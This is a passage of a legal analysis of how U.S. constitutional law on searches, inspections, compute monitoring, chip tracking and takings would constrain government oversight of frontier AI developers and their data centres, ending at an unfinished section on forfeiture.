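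Kansas had detailed kennel rules, but it had inspected boarding and training kennels for only 33 years, and only nine states had comparable inspections. The case went back for trial, and in June 2025 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled for Johnson and permanently barred unannounced routine inspections of such kennels without a warrant (*Johnson v. Smith*, 2025, animallaw.info). Inspectors may still come with a warrant or after a complaint. The state agriculture department told AgWeb that it was abiding by the injunction (*Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*).

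Frank Thompson, a Maine lobster fisherman, lost a similar argument. Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry GPS trackers that report their position minute by minute, according to Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026). Both lower courts held that lobstering is closely regulated. Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative law firm that supported Thompson, objected that the tracker also records his personal trips and that the rule does not stop officials from sharing the data with police. The U.S. Supreme Court's online docket, *Frank Thompson, Petitioner v. Carl Wilson* (2026), shows that the Court asked Maine to respond after the state had waived its right to do so, which normally means that at least one justice was interested. The Court denied Thompson's petition on 5 October 2026, according to AP's *Supreme Court declines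 to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. The denial leaves the rule in force but does not decide whether the lower courts were right.

The Fifth Circuit had ruled the other way in 2023 on GPS trackers for charter fishing boats, holding that charter fishing was a separate industry from commercial fishing and was not closely regulated. An AI company's rights may therefore depend on where its chips are. Texas, which has some of the largest AI data centres, is in the Fifth Circuit.

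Under Hartz's four factors, frontier AI would not qualify today as a closely regulated industry. It has no tradition of warrantless inspection, and none of the four bills in Congress has become law. The building permits and tax rules that apply to data centres also apply to ordinary warehouses, and in *Patel* the Court treated such rules as too general to count. A company that trained a large model in 2026 had no reason to expect an inspection.

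The outcome is less clear if Congress passes a detailed statute. The government's best argument comes from *Dewey*, where the justices mentioned nuclear power because it was new and its dangers could be serious. Frontier AI is also new, and its dangers may be serious. The break-ins of summer 2026 give the government better evidence of danger than Kansas had, since Kansas conceded that kennels are not inherently dangerous. Vratil's ruling helps the government too, because she asked whether kennels were a new industry when regulation began in 1991, not at the time of the trial. If Congress acts in the next few years, AI companies could hardly claim to be an old industry that had long gone unregulated.

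AI companies would reply that a legislature cannot create a closely regulated industry just by ordering inspections of it. Hartz read *Patel* this way and quoted a Third Circuit opinion doubting that the government can lower an industry's expectation of privacy "by simply mandating those inspections". Otherwise, passing any inspection law would be enough to justify the inspections it orders. Companies could also argue that the risk of an AI catastrophe is still speculative, whereas miners were dying every year when Congress passed the mine safety law.

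That reply defeats a bare inspection clause but probably not a full regulatory scheme. A statute that also required registration, security standards, incident reports and independent audits would give companies plenty of notice apart from the inspections. A long history of regulation has been helpful but not essential since *Dewey*, and extensive rules have not been enough since *Patel* if they are the ordinary ones for any business. Danger seems able to make up for a missing history, although courts disagree about how much danger matters. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat it as one factor among several, and the Eighth Circuit seems to require it.

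Woislaw (2025), in *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, opposes the exception and wants to limit warrantless inspections to activities that were subject to them in 1791. But he would also allow them for an inherently dangerous business with no historic analogue, such as a munitions factory. A company training frontier models could fit that description.

Much would depend on how the statute defined the industry. Most data centres do ordinary work such as storing bank records, running shops' websites and streaming films. If Congress declared all data centres closely regulated, a court could find the definition too broad, following the Fifth Circuit's warning against defining an industry too broadly. In the example, a law covering "facilities able to perform more than 10^26 operations in a year" would apply to the data centre's owner but not to an ordinary hosting company.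 The owner could not avoid the law by arguing that it only rented its chips to a developer. In 2019 the Eighth Circuit rejected a similar argument from a rancher who said his dump truck was not part of the trucking industry.

State legislatures would find it harder than Congress to justify warrantless inspections of AI companies. Kansas lost its kennel inspection case partly because so few states inspected kennels in the same way, and the first state to order warrantless inspections of AI companies would have no other state to cite as an example.

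### Must officials choose the least intrusive search?

The Fourth Amendment does not require officials to use the least intrusive search available. In *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld random drug tests for school athletes in Oregon. The family challenging the tests argued that the school could instead test only the pupils it suspected, but the Court replied that it had repeatedly refused to hold that only the least intrusive search is reasonable. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a Californian police department had read an officer's pager messages to find out whether its character limit was too low. The appeals court had listed several less intrusive ways to find out, but the justices held that these alternatives did not make the search unreasonable.

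The owner of the example data centre would therefore gain little by showing that on-chip metering catches almost as many unlicensed runs as monthly inspection does.

Under *Burger*, the government must show that inspecting *without a warrant* is necessary, compared with doing the same inspection with one. Hartz read *Barlow's* and *Patel* as requiring evidence from practice that owners often refuse entry, or that inspectors could not cope with the number of warrants they would need. In Kansas, no boarding or training kennel had refused a routine inspection since 2018, and the state had never used its power to get an administrative warrant, although a judge could issue one in 15 minutes or less. Most serious violations, such as a leaking roof or a neglected dog, would still have been there when the inspector came back with a warrant.

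This condition would be hard for an AI regulator to meet. Chips and cooling equipment resemble the leaking roof, since nobody could move 30,000 chips in the time it takes an inspector to get a warrant. Software is more like the guns in *Biswell*, because a developer could stop a training run in seconds and delete logs or copy weights elsewhere soon afterwards. But an inspector who gets a warrant in advance, without notice to the owner, can still arrive unannounced. Monthly visits to forty data centres would require 480 warrants a year, which would take a judge only 120 hours at 15 minutes each. If leading developers keep showing their models to the government voluntarily, it will be even harder to prove that warrants would hinder inspections.

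The government would answer that courts have sometimes trusted the legislature to decide whether warrants would hinder inspections. In *Dewey*, the Court required only, on this point, that Congress could reasonably conclude that warrants would hinder mine inspections. A judge who followed *Dewey* might accept a finding by Congress that AI companies could destroy evidence before inspectors got a warrant, but one who followed Hartz would ask for proof. Lawmakers who want warrantless inspections would benefit from collecting that proof before they vote.

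Some scholars want a stricter test. In *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, Hans (2018) argues that the early cases treated mass inspections as a last resort, for when searches based on individual suspicion would not work. He proposes that courts also require inspections to be narrowly tailored, which they do not do now. Under his proposal, officials would inspect the example data centre when a log or meter reading looked wrong instead of every month.

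### What can replace a warrant?

Governments lose some inspection cases because the statute is too vague. An Illinois liquor inspection law failed because it did not limit when searches could take place, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In *Generis v Donley* (2026), a judge refused the Michigan liquor commissioners' request to dismiss a Saginaw bar's challenge to their inspection powers, since the state still had to satisfy the *Burger* conditions. Liquor has the longest history of warrantless inspection of any industry, so courts are unlikely to be more lenient with a new AI law.

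The fullest recent discussion comes from New York's cannabis law. In 2024, state inspectors and as many as 20 armed officers entered Brecken Gold, a licensed hemp shop in Manhattan, without a warrant. They searched the basement and locked cabinets and took goods that the shop valued at $100,000. In *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd*, Marcelle (2025) ruled for several shops, including Brecken Gold. He had no doubt that cannabis and hemp sales are closely regulated, but he found that the law put too few limits on inspectors and issued a preliminary injunction against the warrantless inspections.

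That ruling no longer stands. An appeals court unanimously overturned the injunction on 11 June 2026. Corcoran (2026), in *Matter of Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis*, pointed to limits in the statute and the regulations under it:

- Inspectors may visit only defined places, such as business premises and vehicles.
- The regulations list the products and records that inspectors may examine and the people whom they may interview.
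- Inspectors may not break into locked areas. A licensee who refuses to cooperate gets a citation and then a hearing.

The decision helps inspectors less than it seems to, because the shops had attacked the law as a whole and so had to show that no inspection under it could ever be lawful. They also did not seriously dispute that their trade was closely regulated or that warrantless inspections were necessary. Their complaints about what happened in particular shops must first go through the state's own hearings. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches* (2026) quotes their lawyer as saying that the court had allowed an "end-run around the Constitution for criminal enforcement". Corcoran answered, citing *Burger*, that an inspection does not become unlawful because police take part or because it uncovers a crime. That matters for the AI bills because two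 of them carry long prison sentences.

By these standards, the inspection clause in the AI Kill Switch Act lacks detail. Its trigger and purpose, checking compliance with an emergency order, are clear, but it does not specify which rooms or records inspectors could examine, or at what hours. Regulations could fill those gaps, since the court in Corcoran read New York's regulations together with its statute. But under the earlier decision in Marcelle, a regulation without a statute behind it is not enough.

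A licensing law could also require every licensee to consent to inspection, as Kansas did. Vratil held that Kansas could not make a licence depend on accepting unconstitutional searches. Corcoran counted New York's consent rule in the state's favour because it helped shop owners know to expect visits. The two rulings are compatible because a consent clause gives notice of lawful inspections without making unlawful ones valid.

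The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers might still be subject to the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the amendment covered drug tests by private railways because federal rules had encouraged the tests. A verifier looks even more like a government inspector if the law requires companies to admit it and it reports to the government.

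### Four ways to inspect the example data centre

The four kinds of inspection raise different legal problems, so a statute should not put them all in one clause.

| Method | What officials need by default | Terms that would make it defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visit | Consent or an administrative warrant | Fixed frequency, working hours, a list of areas and equipment |
| Unannounced visit | An administrative warrant issued without notice to the owner | A maximum number of visits, named triggers for extra ones, and evidence for any power to skip the warrant |
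| Demand for documents | A subpoena or similar order that the company can contest | Named categories of records, a duty to preserve them, no penalties until a neutral decision-maker has ruled |
| Direct testing of weights | Consent, or a warrant or order that names the tests | Tests on the developer's own machines, no copies, limits on who sees the results |

Scheduled visits are the easiest to defend because they do not depend on surprise, so officials can get a warrant without making them less effective. They are also the easiest to evade, because a developer who knows the dates can pause an unlicensed run for each visit. On the example's chips, such a run takes just under 39 days, so it would overlap with one or two monthly visits, and pausing for them would delay it by a day or two. Scheduled visits suit things that a developer cannot hide, such as the number of chips, the power supply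 and the locks on the doors.

The 95 per cent detection rate assumed for monthly inspection probably depends on surprise. With a warrant, an unannounced visit would be lawful even if frontier AI never became a closely regulated industry. Without one, the government would have to show that the industry was closely regulated and then meet all three *Burger* conditions. A sensible statute would normally require a warrant and allow entry without one only in an emergency, such as a model copying itself to outside systems. If the owner refused entry, officials could go to court, as under the mining law in *Dewey*, where the hearing also let a company raise special privacy concerns. A standing right of entry might also count as a taking under *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), but that is a separate question about property.

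Inspectors can demand documents without entering a data centre, and *See* allows agencies to issue subpoenas that are limited in scope, relevant and specific. The company must be able to get a court to review the demand before it is penalised. A fine of $1 million a day, the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would make that right useless if it accrued while the company waited for a hearing. Requiring the company to preserve its logs until then would protect the evidence, just as a police officer can guard a hotel's register while the hotel waits for its hearing.

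Records from a data centre may also contain information about the developer's customers, who would normally have no say in whether the records are handed over. Hans warns of the privacy risk with an example from New York, where the taxi regulator released trip data in 2014 after trying to remove identifying details. A computer scientist reversed the anonymisation, and a graduate student then used photographs of celebrities to track their journeys. An AI regulator that wants to know how much computation a customer used does not need to see what the customer typed, and the statute should make this explicit. The developer's own rights over records held by its cloud provider depend on a different line of cases.

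If a model is on public sale, officials can buy access like any other customer, and that is not a search. Examining the weights of an unreleased model is closer to searching a locked laboratory, because secrecy is a large part of their value. A law could let government testers run specified tests on the developer's own computers, such as whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and then leave without a copy. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's demand for the weights themselves would be hard to describe as limited in scope, and it would give officials much more than they need to find out whether a model is dangerous.

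## May the state monitor what runs on AI chips and cloud services?

Cloud providers already record who uses their chips and how much, so officials could learn much of what an inspector would look for without entering a data centre. Congress could probably require reports of customers' identities and compute use without a warrant, but it probably could not let officials read customers' training data or model weights without one. The hardest case is a law that requires a provider to use its own measurements to infer what a customer is doing.

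### Five things to monitor

| What officials would learn | How they would get it | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Identity checks by the cloud provider, covering owners and stated purpose | Nearly; providers would need to compare results |
| How much compute the customer used | Billing records, or a meter on the chip | Records yes, tamper-proof meters no |
| Where a chip is | A coded exchange between the chip and a server at a known place | Needs more work against tampering |
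| What kind of work the chip is doing | Software that reads power use, network traffic and chip activity | Yes, if customers are honest |
| Training data or model weights | The customer's files, or tests that report only a result | Files only if the provider can read them; result-only tests need research |

The table lists the methods roughly from least to most intrusive. A chip's location reveals less about its user than a daily record of its work. But checking location requires a feature inside the owner's hardware, while a cloud provider can determine usage from its invoices.

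Billing records are the easiest source, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates them as usable today because providers already log the type of chip, the hours used, the network links and the power drawn. But each provider sees only its own customers. If the developer at the example data centre divided a run of 10^26 operations evenly among four providers, each would record only a quarter of the threshold, and identity checks would expose the split only if the providers compared names. Ansari also describes a proposal for providers to set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, which requires no access to customers' data or code. In the example, a warning at half the threshold would come about 19 days into the 39-day run, leaving officials about 20 days to act.

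Classifying workloads is less reliable. In tests that Ansari reports, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. It would also flag honest customers by mistake. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 100 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of the training runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, such as climate simulations, so about five flags in six would be false.

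Chips that securely counted their own operations would fill many of these gaps. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but they were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against someone determined to cheat. Engineers have proposed adding thousands of small security blocks to each chip, or a separate processor in a tamper-proof case that checks everything entering and leaving the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and four more years before enough chips have it. If chip firms started now, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until the on-chip meter assumed in the example is available, the milder alternatives to inspection are self-reports and provider logs.

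Some designs would give officials a number or a test result instead of the underlying files. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could issue checkable reports of how much compute a run used, how many chips it linked together or where they were. Similar mechanisms might let outsiders evaluate a model without handling its weights. Even the numbers can be commercially sensitive, because if daily compute totals leaked, rivals could see when a developer started its next large model, how big the run was and when it failed.

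### Records that a provider holds

The Fourth Amendment protects information mainly when a person can reasonably expect it to stay private. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), a depositor had no protected interest in the cheques and deposit slips held by his bank, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a telephone customer had none in the numbers he dialled.

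In *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that the doctrine probably covers usage metrics, such as compute purchased and usage logs, because providers record them for ordinary business purposes and they don't include the content of a customer's work. Appeals courts have treated IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, the same way.

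*Smith* supports this step well. Police had asked the phone company to install a device that recorded the numbers dialled from Smith's home, and the Court thought it made no difference whether the company would otherwise have kept a record. A government could use the same reasoning if it required providers to start counting operations.

Customers' identities are even easier for the state to collect. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs, along with the customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. The proposal rested partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later for reasons unrelated to the Fourth Amendment.

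The third-party doctrine defeats only the customer's objection. A provider keeps its own rights in its records, as hotels did in *Patel*, so it could insist on precompliance review before handing them over. The doctrine doesn't apply to a developer that owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, because no third party holds the records. Officials would instead rely on the government's power to require reports from companies. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from salt producers to check that they were obeying an order, and said that companies cannot claim the same privacy as individuals. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it upheld rules that made banks keep records of customers' transactions and report large cash ones. A duty to report compute totals every quarter would resemble the requirements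 upheld in these cases, as long as the law specified which figures to report.

### Training data and weights

Content gets much stronger protection. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), federal investigators had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit held that he could reasonably expect the contents to stay private, even though the provider's terms allowed it some access to them. Warshak was on trial for business fraud, so the protection is not limited to personal correspondence.

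Lu applies the same idea to data and models stored in the cloud. Many customers encrypt their files and keep the keys. Some also use confidential computing, which processes data inside sealed hardware so that even the provider cannot read it. She compares these precautions to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy, because decoding a message is like translating it from a foreign language. His critics reply that encryption keeps people out as a lock does, because nobody can guess a strong key, whereas anyone can learn a language.

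That debate matters less than it did, because the court in *Warshak* protected emails that the provider was able to read. A developer probably doesn't need encryption to have a Fourth Amendment claim. Encryption matters more in practice, since a provider cannot report what it cannot read unless the law also makes it redesign its service. (Lu argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would be compelled speech, which is a First Amendment question.)

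Governments might argue instead that customers consented to monitoring in the terms of service. In 2020 a federal court in California held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive storage had consented to a search by accepting terms that allowed it, but the court in *Warshak* doubted that user agreements would usually remove a user's privacy protection. Lu found no major cloud provider whose terms said it would monitor content for law enforcement. Congress could require such a clause, but consent required by statute is hard to call voluntary. If a provider chose to adopt the clause, an AI company would find it harder than an ordinary user to deny that it had consented, because its lawyers would have read the contract and perhaps negotiated it.

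### When does a provider search for the government?

The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so a cloud provider that looks through files for its own reasons does not violate it. If the provider acts as the government's agent, its search counts as a government search.

The leading example is *United States v. Miller*, a 2020 Sixth Circuit decision unrelated to the bank case of the same name. Google had matched a customer's files against digital fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires companies to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to look. The court held that Google was not a government agent, and distinguished this duty to report from a law that would compel a company to search its customers' files. Lu concludes that a cloud provider forced to search training data for dangerous projects could well become a government agent.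 Providers are not known to examine customers' models today, so they could hardly claim a business reason for the search. *Skinner*, the railway drug-testing case, supports her conclusion, since a legal duty to search goes further than the encouragement that was enough there.

She thinks the 2024 proposal would not have made providers into government agents, because it covered only training runs they knew about. But a provider has good reasons not to know. Microsoft could say that abuse images on its service would damage its reputation, whereas a cloud company gains little from examining a paying customer's model and advertises confidentiality. Legislators who rely on voluntary searches may therefore get few reports, but a law that compels searches must meet the Fourth Amendment's requirements, usually through a warrant or a properly limited inspection scheme.

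Even if the provider acts as the government's agent, it conducts a search only if it examines something in which the customer has a privacy interest. Adding up chip-hours on its own invoices would not be a search, even if a statute required it. Workload classification is a harder case because the software reads the provider's own measurements, which favours the government, but uses them to infer what happens inside machines that the customer has rented. In 2018 the Seventh Circuit held that a city was conducting a search when it collected households' electricity readings every 15 minutes, because the readings showed what people did at home. It still found the search reasonable, since the city was running a utility and not investigating crimes. People have a weaker privacy interest in a data centre than in their homes, so a court would probably accept classification for regulatory purposes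 too.

The legality of what officials do after a flag is more doubtful. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have required a warrant before officials open a flagged file that no employee has viewed, while the Fifth and Sixth have not. The Sixth Circuit relied on the accuracy of Google's matching, and a classifier whose flags are mostly false would not deserve the same trust. Such a flag probably would not establish probable cause by itself either, because probable cause requires a "fair probability" that a search will turn up evidence.

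### How far does *Chatrie* reach?

These precedents must now be read alongside the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a credit union robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous records for 19 users, then fuller movements for nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The records came from Location History, an optional Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes.

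On 29 June 2026 the Court held, six to three, that police had conducted a search when they acquired those records. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The majority relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that acquiring seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company was a search. It refused to exempt shorter periods, although police had sought only two hours of data. It also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, reasoning as in *Carpenter* that location records reveal far more than bank slips or dialled numbers, and that people do not really choose to share them through ordinary phone use.

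The Court did not decide whether the search was unreasonable. It left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether, at each of the three stages, the warrant was specific enough and police had probable cause. The Fourth Circuit may also reconsider whether the officers' good-faith reliance on the warrant allows prosecutors to use the evidence.

Neither reason for setting aside the third-party doctrine applies to records of compute use. A total of chip-hours does not show whether anyone visited a doctor or attended a political meeting, and people can take part in modern life without renting thousands of AI chips. Kagan wrote throughout about individuals and their phones. The Court also distinguished *Smith* and the 1976 *Miller* without overruling them, so customer names and usage totals probably remain unprotected.

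Stored content has a stronger claim to protection than dialled numbers. WilmerHale's client note *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* cites the majority's remark that people reasonably regard emails, documents and photographs as their own even when Google stores them. The firm expects this reasoning to protect more kinds of cloud data. Training data and weights are much more like documents than dialled numbers, and the developer has usually paid for them, controls them and keeps them secret. The majority also refused to exempt short searches, so if reading a customer's training data is a search, a rule letting officials sample it for only five minutes would still need justifying under the Fourth Amendment.

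Gorsuch's opinion could help AI companies more than Kagan's. He would ask whether the government searched a person's "papers" or "effects", and he counted Chatrie's records as property because Google's agreement called them the user's information and let Chatrie edit or delete them. A company's weights would easily count as its property under that test, and the company would not need to show that they reveal anyone's private life. Gorsuch also treated Google's compelled search of its own database as a government search, which supports Lu's point about agents. But no other justice joined his opinion.

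In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito complained that the majority had given courts no clear boundary, and asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. Compute records could raise the same question if they became detailed enough. A monthly total is like a bank statement, but second-by-second readings of memory and network traffic could reveal how a developer trains its models, which is much closer to content.

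### Compulsory logs and gun-shop cameras

A monitoring law would probably require companies to keep records as well as hand them over. The closest recent precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Richards v. Newsom* (2026), about a California law that requires licensed gun dealers to record video and sound around the clock and keep the recordings for a year. The recordings must cover entrances, displays and sales counters. Dealers and gun-rights groups argued that the state conducted a search as soon as a camera started recording.

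The judges rejected that theory on 27 August 2026. They read *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* to mean that a search occurs when the government obtains the data. No official had entered the shops to install the cameras, and the dealers had not become state actors by running them. The court noted that many gun shops already had security cameras, and compared the shops with the banks in *California Bankers*, which had kept similar records before any rule required them to. Even the judge who dissented in part did not dispute this reasoning, and his Fourth Amendment objection was that inspectors had too much discretion over dealers who work from home.

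The comparison suits compute logs well. Cloud providers already keep usage records for billing, so a duty to keep them for a year would add little burden. The ruling binds federal trial courts in California and Washington, where Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have their main offices. The Ninth Circuit also rejected the claim that the camera requirement was a taking, partly because the dealers chose, owned and installed the equipment. A company forced to buy chips with built-in meters would lose a takings claim for the same reason.

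The comparison is limited because the judges applied three tests for state action that the plaintiffs had proposed, none of which was simply whether the government had compelled the conduct, one of the Sixth Circuit's tests in the Google case. Also, a dealer who records his own shop is different from a provider that opens customers' files. The decision therefore supports compulsory logging but not compulsory searches of content.

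It also depends on keeping the recording of data separate from officials' access to it. California's officials may look at a dealer's system only to check that it complies with the law, and only where they would not generally need a warrant. For wider access, they need a warrant or another court order. A chip that sent every reading straight to a regulator would remove this separation, making it more like the trackers on Maine's lobster boats. Drafters could preserve the separation by requiring the company to store the readings and letting officials demand them on stated grounds.

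### Tracking where chips are

Congress has considered location checks mainly to stop exported chips from reaching China through other countries. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export. Like the four bills on AI models, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it.

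One way to verify a chip's location is for a server at a known place to send it a coded challenge and time the reply. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time. The check can confirm that a chip is in the right region without revealing what it is computing.

The Fourth Amendment is a small obstacle to such a law. *Chatrie* protects the location of phones because people carry them everywhere, whereas an AI chip usually stays in a rack. Foreign buyers have an even weaker argument, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment does not protect the property of non-resident foreigners abroad. An American who owns chips in the United States could object more plausibly if officials attached the device themselves, because in *United States v. Jones* (2012) the Court treated police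 putting a GPS tracker on a car as a search.

### Is monitoring milder than inspection?

Monitoring can be less intrusive than inspection because it can let officials answer a narrow question without entering the building. An inspector checking for an unlicensed training run may walk past other customers' machines, see staff at work and overhear conversations, whereas a usage log shows how much computing one customer used. In the example, self-reports and provider logs would catch most unlicensed runs, so officials could visit only when a figure looked wrong. The Fourth Amendment does not require officials to use the less intrusive method, but a legislature could.

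Critics can reply that a meter keeps recording after an inspector would have left. In *Carpenter*, the Court worried that phone records let police reconstruct anyone's past movements, including those of people whom nobody had suspected at the time. A year of detailed logs would similarly let officials reconstruct every cloud customer's past computing activity, which a visit to the data centre would not. Officials might also reuse the data for other purposes, as opponents of Maine's boat trackers feared.

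What officials can learn from a log depends more on what it records than on how long it runs. They would learn less from a year of one developer's daily totals, which is 365 numbers, than from an afternoon reading its code. If providers reported only customers that passed half the threshold, most customers would never appear in a government file. A statute could set a date for deleting the records and forbid their use for other purposes. With those limits, monitoring the quantity of compute is a good substitute for many routine visits, but monitoring content is not, because it would give officials continuous access to the material a company most wants to keep secret.

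Some proposed on-chip meters raise a further problem because they limit computation as well as measure it. In one design that Ansari describes, each security block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. In another, the chip stops when it reaches a preset number of operations. A law that required such chips for monitoring would also let whoever controlled the allowance halt a training run remotely, without a seizure or a hearing.

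## When may the state seize chips or order a model shut down?

If a regulator withholds the allowance that chips need to keep running, the owner keeps the hardware but loses the use of it. United States law treats losing the use of hardware very differently from losing the hardware itself. If officials take chips for public use, the government must pay for them. If they order a company to stop running a model that they reasonably think is dangerous, the government usually pays nothing, and in an emergency it can hold the hearing afterwards. Officials also need statutory authority, which is currently their weakest point. Congress has clearly authorised the seizure of smuggled chips, but no federal law in force gives an agency a general power to shut down an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to do roughly that, on doubtful authority.

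| Measure | What the owner loses | Main constitutional limit | Does the government pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary seizure | Possession, until someone decides the case | Reasonableness and a timely hearing | Usually not |
| Forfeiture | Ownership, because of a link to an offence | No grossly disproportional punishment | No |
| Taking | Ownership or possession, for public use | Just compensation | Yes |
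| Order to stop using or delete | Use of the chips or model | Due process, and occasionally compensation | Usually not |

### Taking chips and copying weights

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this rule protects movable goods, such as a car, as fully as land. A federal scheme to support raisin prices made growers hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one season, for little or nothing. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. A law that made AI companies give a tenth of their chips to a public research cluster would be unconstitutional for the same reason unless Congress paid for the chips.

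If the government seized a data centre and ran its own models there, it would also owe compensation. The Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Supreme Court made the government pay for using it. During the same war, the government ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for other work, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the owners received no compensation. The Court stressed that the government had never occupied or used the mines. An order to switch off a data centre looks more like the order to close the mines than the takeover of the laundry.

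Model weights are harder to classify than chips because the government can take a copy and leave the developer with a working model. The developer may still lose secrecy, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Supreme Court considered when such a loss is a taking. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and a 1978 law let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that trade secrets are property and that whether the government had taken them depended on what it had promised. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Companies that submitted data after the 1978 law knew its terms and accepted them in exchange for registration, so using or disclosing their data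 under those terms was not a taking.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's demand for weights would therefore probably not be a taking if officials kept the copy secret and used it only for testing. If they promised secrecy and then published the weights or gave them to a rival, the owner would have a strong claim for an enormous sum. The promise needs to be explicit. In *Monsanto*, a general criminal law against federal employees leaking trade secrets was not a sufficient guarantee. The version of the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information requests, so officials would not have to release them, but it does not clearly forbid officials from doing so.

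Forcing owners to let officials in may also count as taking their property. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the rule was a taking even though the visits were brief, because it removed the growers' right to exclude people. The dissenting justices and the state farm labour board, which was defending the rule, warned that such a ruling would endanger ordinary government inspections. The majority replied that owners never had a right to keep out officials making a reasonable search, so an inspection that satisfies the Fourth Amendment is not a taking. It added that the government may require access as a condition of a licence or permit, if the access relates to the activity's risks and is roughly proportional to them. The majority thought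 ordinary health and safety inspections would easily meet this test.

American takings law thus contains a small proportionality test, and it favours a licensing regime over a bare right of entry. The dispute would be over whether permission to train a large model is a benefit to which the government can attach conditions. In *Monsanto* the benefit was permission to sell hazardous chemicals. In *Horne* the government made the same argument about selling raisins, and Chief Justice John Roberts rejected it, writing, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." AI companies would argue that computation is an ordinary business, like growing raisins. That argument is persuasive for a data centre that hosts shops' websites, but much less so for a model that can write working attacks on software.

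### Property that endangers the public

An older rule lets the state end a danger without compensating the owner. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, and the state then prohibited making alcohol. The building was worth $10,000 as a brewery and at most $2,500 for any other use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court held that a valid ban on a harmful use is not a taking. It went further in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), upholding a Virginia order that made owners near apple orchards cut down red cedars carrying a fungus that was harmless to the cedars but ruined apple trees. The owners kept the timber and received $100 towards the cost of felling, but nothing for the value of the standing trees.

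Chips resemble Mugler's building, since almost any chip that trains a dangerous model can also run harmless ones. The rule supports an order to stop a particular use of the chips much better than an order to scrap them. Weights may be more like the cedars. If a model reliably helps people make biological weapons, the weights themselves are dangerous, and deleting them could count as abating the danger. But deletion works only if nobody else has a copy. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu concedes that the Kill Switch Act, as written, does not reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

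The state cannot avoid compensating a landowner just by calling a use harmful. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court required compensation when a rule removes all economic value from land, unless existing property or nuisance law already barred the use. The Court also warned owners of movable goods that new regulation might make their property worthless. A developer whose model became unlawful would therefore probably lose a claim based only on the lost value.

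Courts assess less drastic orders under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), weighing the order's economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Temporary orders are hard to challenge. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. AI companies could fairly answer that a model, unlike land, loses value during a pause. If rivals overtake a model within a year, a 90-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act uses up a quarter of its commercial life, and each renewal uses up another.

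### How much may the state forfeit?

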